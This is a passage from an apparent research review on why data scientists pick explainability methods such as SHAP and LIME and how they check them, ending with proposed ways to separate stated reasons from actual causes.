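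Eight of the 34 respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. The most common check, used by 15 people, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. Bhatt and colleagues had found the same habit in companies, where experts' judgment served as the unofficial standard. This comparison tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. If a model relies on a photographer's tag, a faithful explanation should surprise an expert, and a user who trusts only unsurprising explanations would discard it.

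### Stated reasons and actual causes

The reasons people give for choosing a method depend on how researchers ask. In the online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants who had to choose between two conflicting explanations often cited a method's theory. Respondents describing their own projects in 2026 more often cited ease and popularity. Both groups may have been sincere, but comparing two charts on a screen differs from having to finish a project.

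Questionnaires may miss some of the influences on users' choices. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups". Official guidance can have a similar effect. According to Rawal and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency recommended measures such as SHAP and LIME in a 2024 paper for monitoring models that are hard to interpret. A drug company that follows this advice might describe SHAP as the popular choice without mentioning the regulator. The guidance came too late to explain SHAP's early spread, but it could help keep SHAP in use.

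Three kinds of data could separate the reasons people give from the causes of their choices:

- **Project histories.** Code repositories record when a team installed a package, which methods it ran and which it dropped. They could show whether a team compared several methods or used the first one that worked, and whether it settled on a method only after seeing the pictures.
- **The timing of changes in use.** If convenience drives choices, use should rise when easier software appears, even without new evidence of quality. Researchers could compare papers by people who used LightGBM after it added SHAP with papers by people whose tree software had no built-in version. If evidence drives choices, guided backpropagation should have declined after it failed the randomization tests in 2018, and a yearly count within one field would show whether it did.
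- **Experiments.** Researchers could give data scientists the same model and two explanation methods, and vary at random which method came with better documentation, more GitHub stars or better test results. Afterward they could ask the participants for their reasons.

Of these, only an experiment would measure the gap directly. If better documentation changed many people's choices but few of them mentioned it, their stated reasons would be a poor guide. But participants in an experiment don't have to satisfy a manager or persuade a reviewer, so researchers would still need project histories to learn how much those pressures matter.
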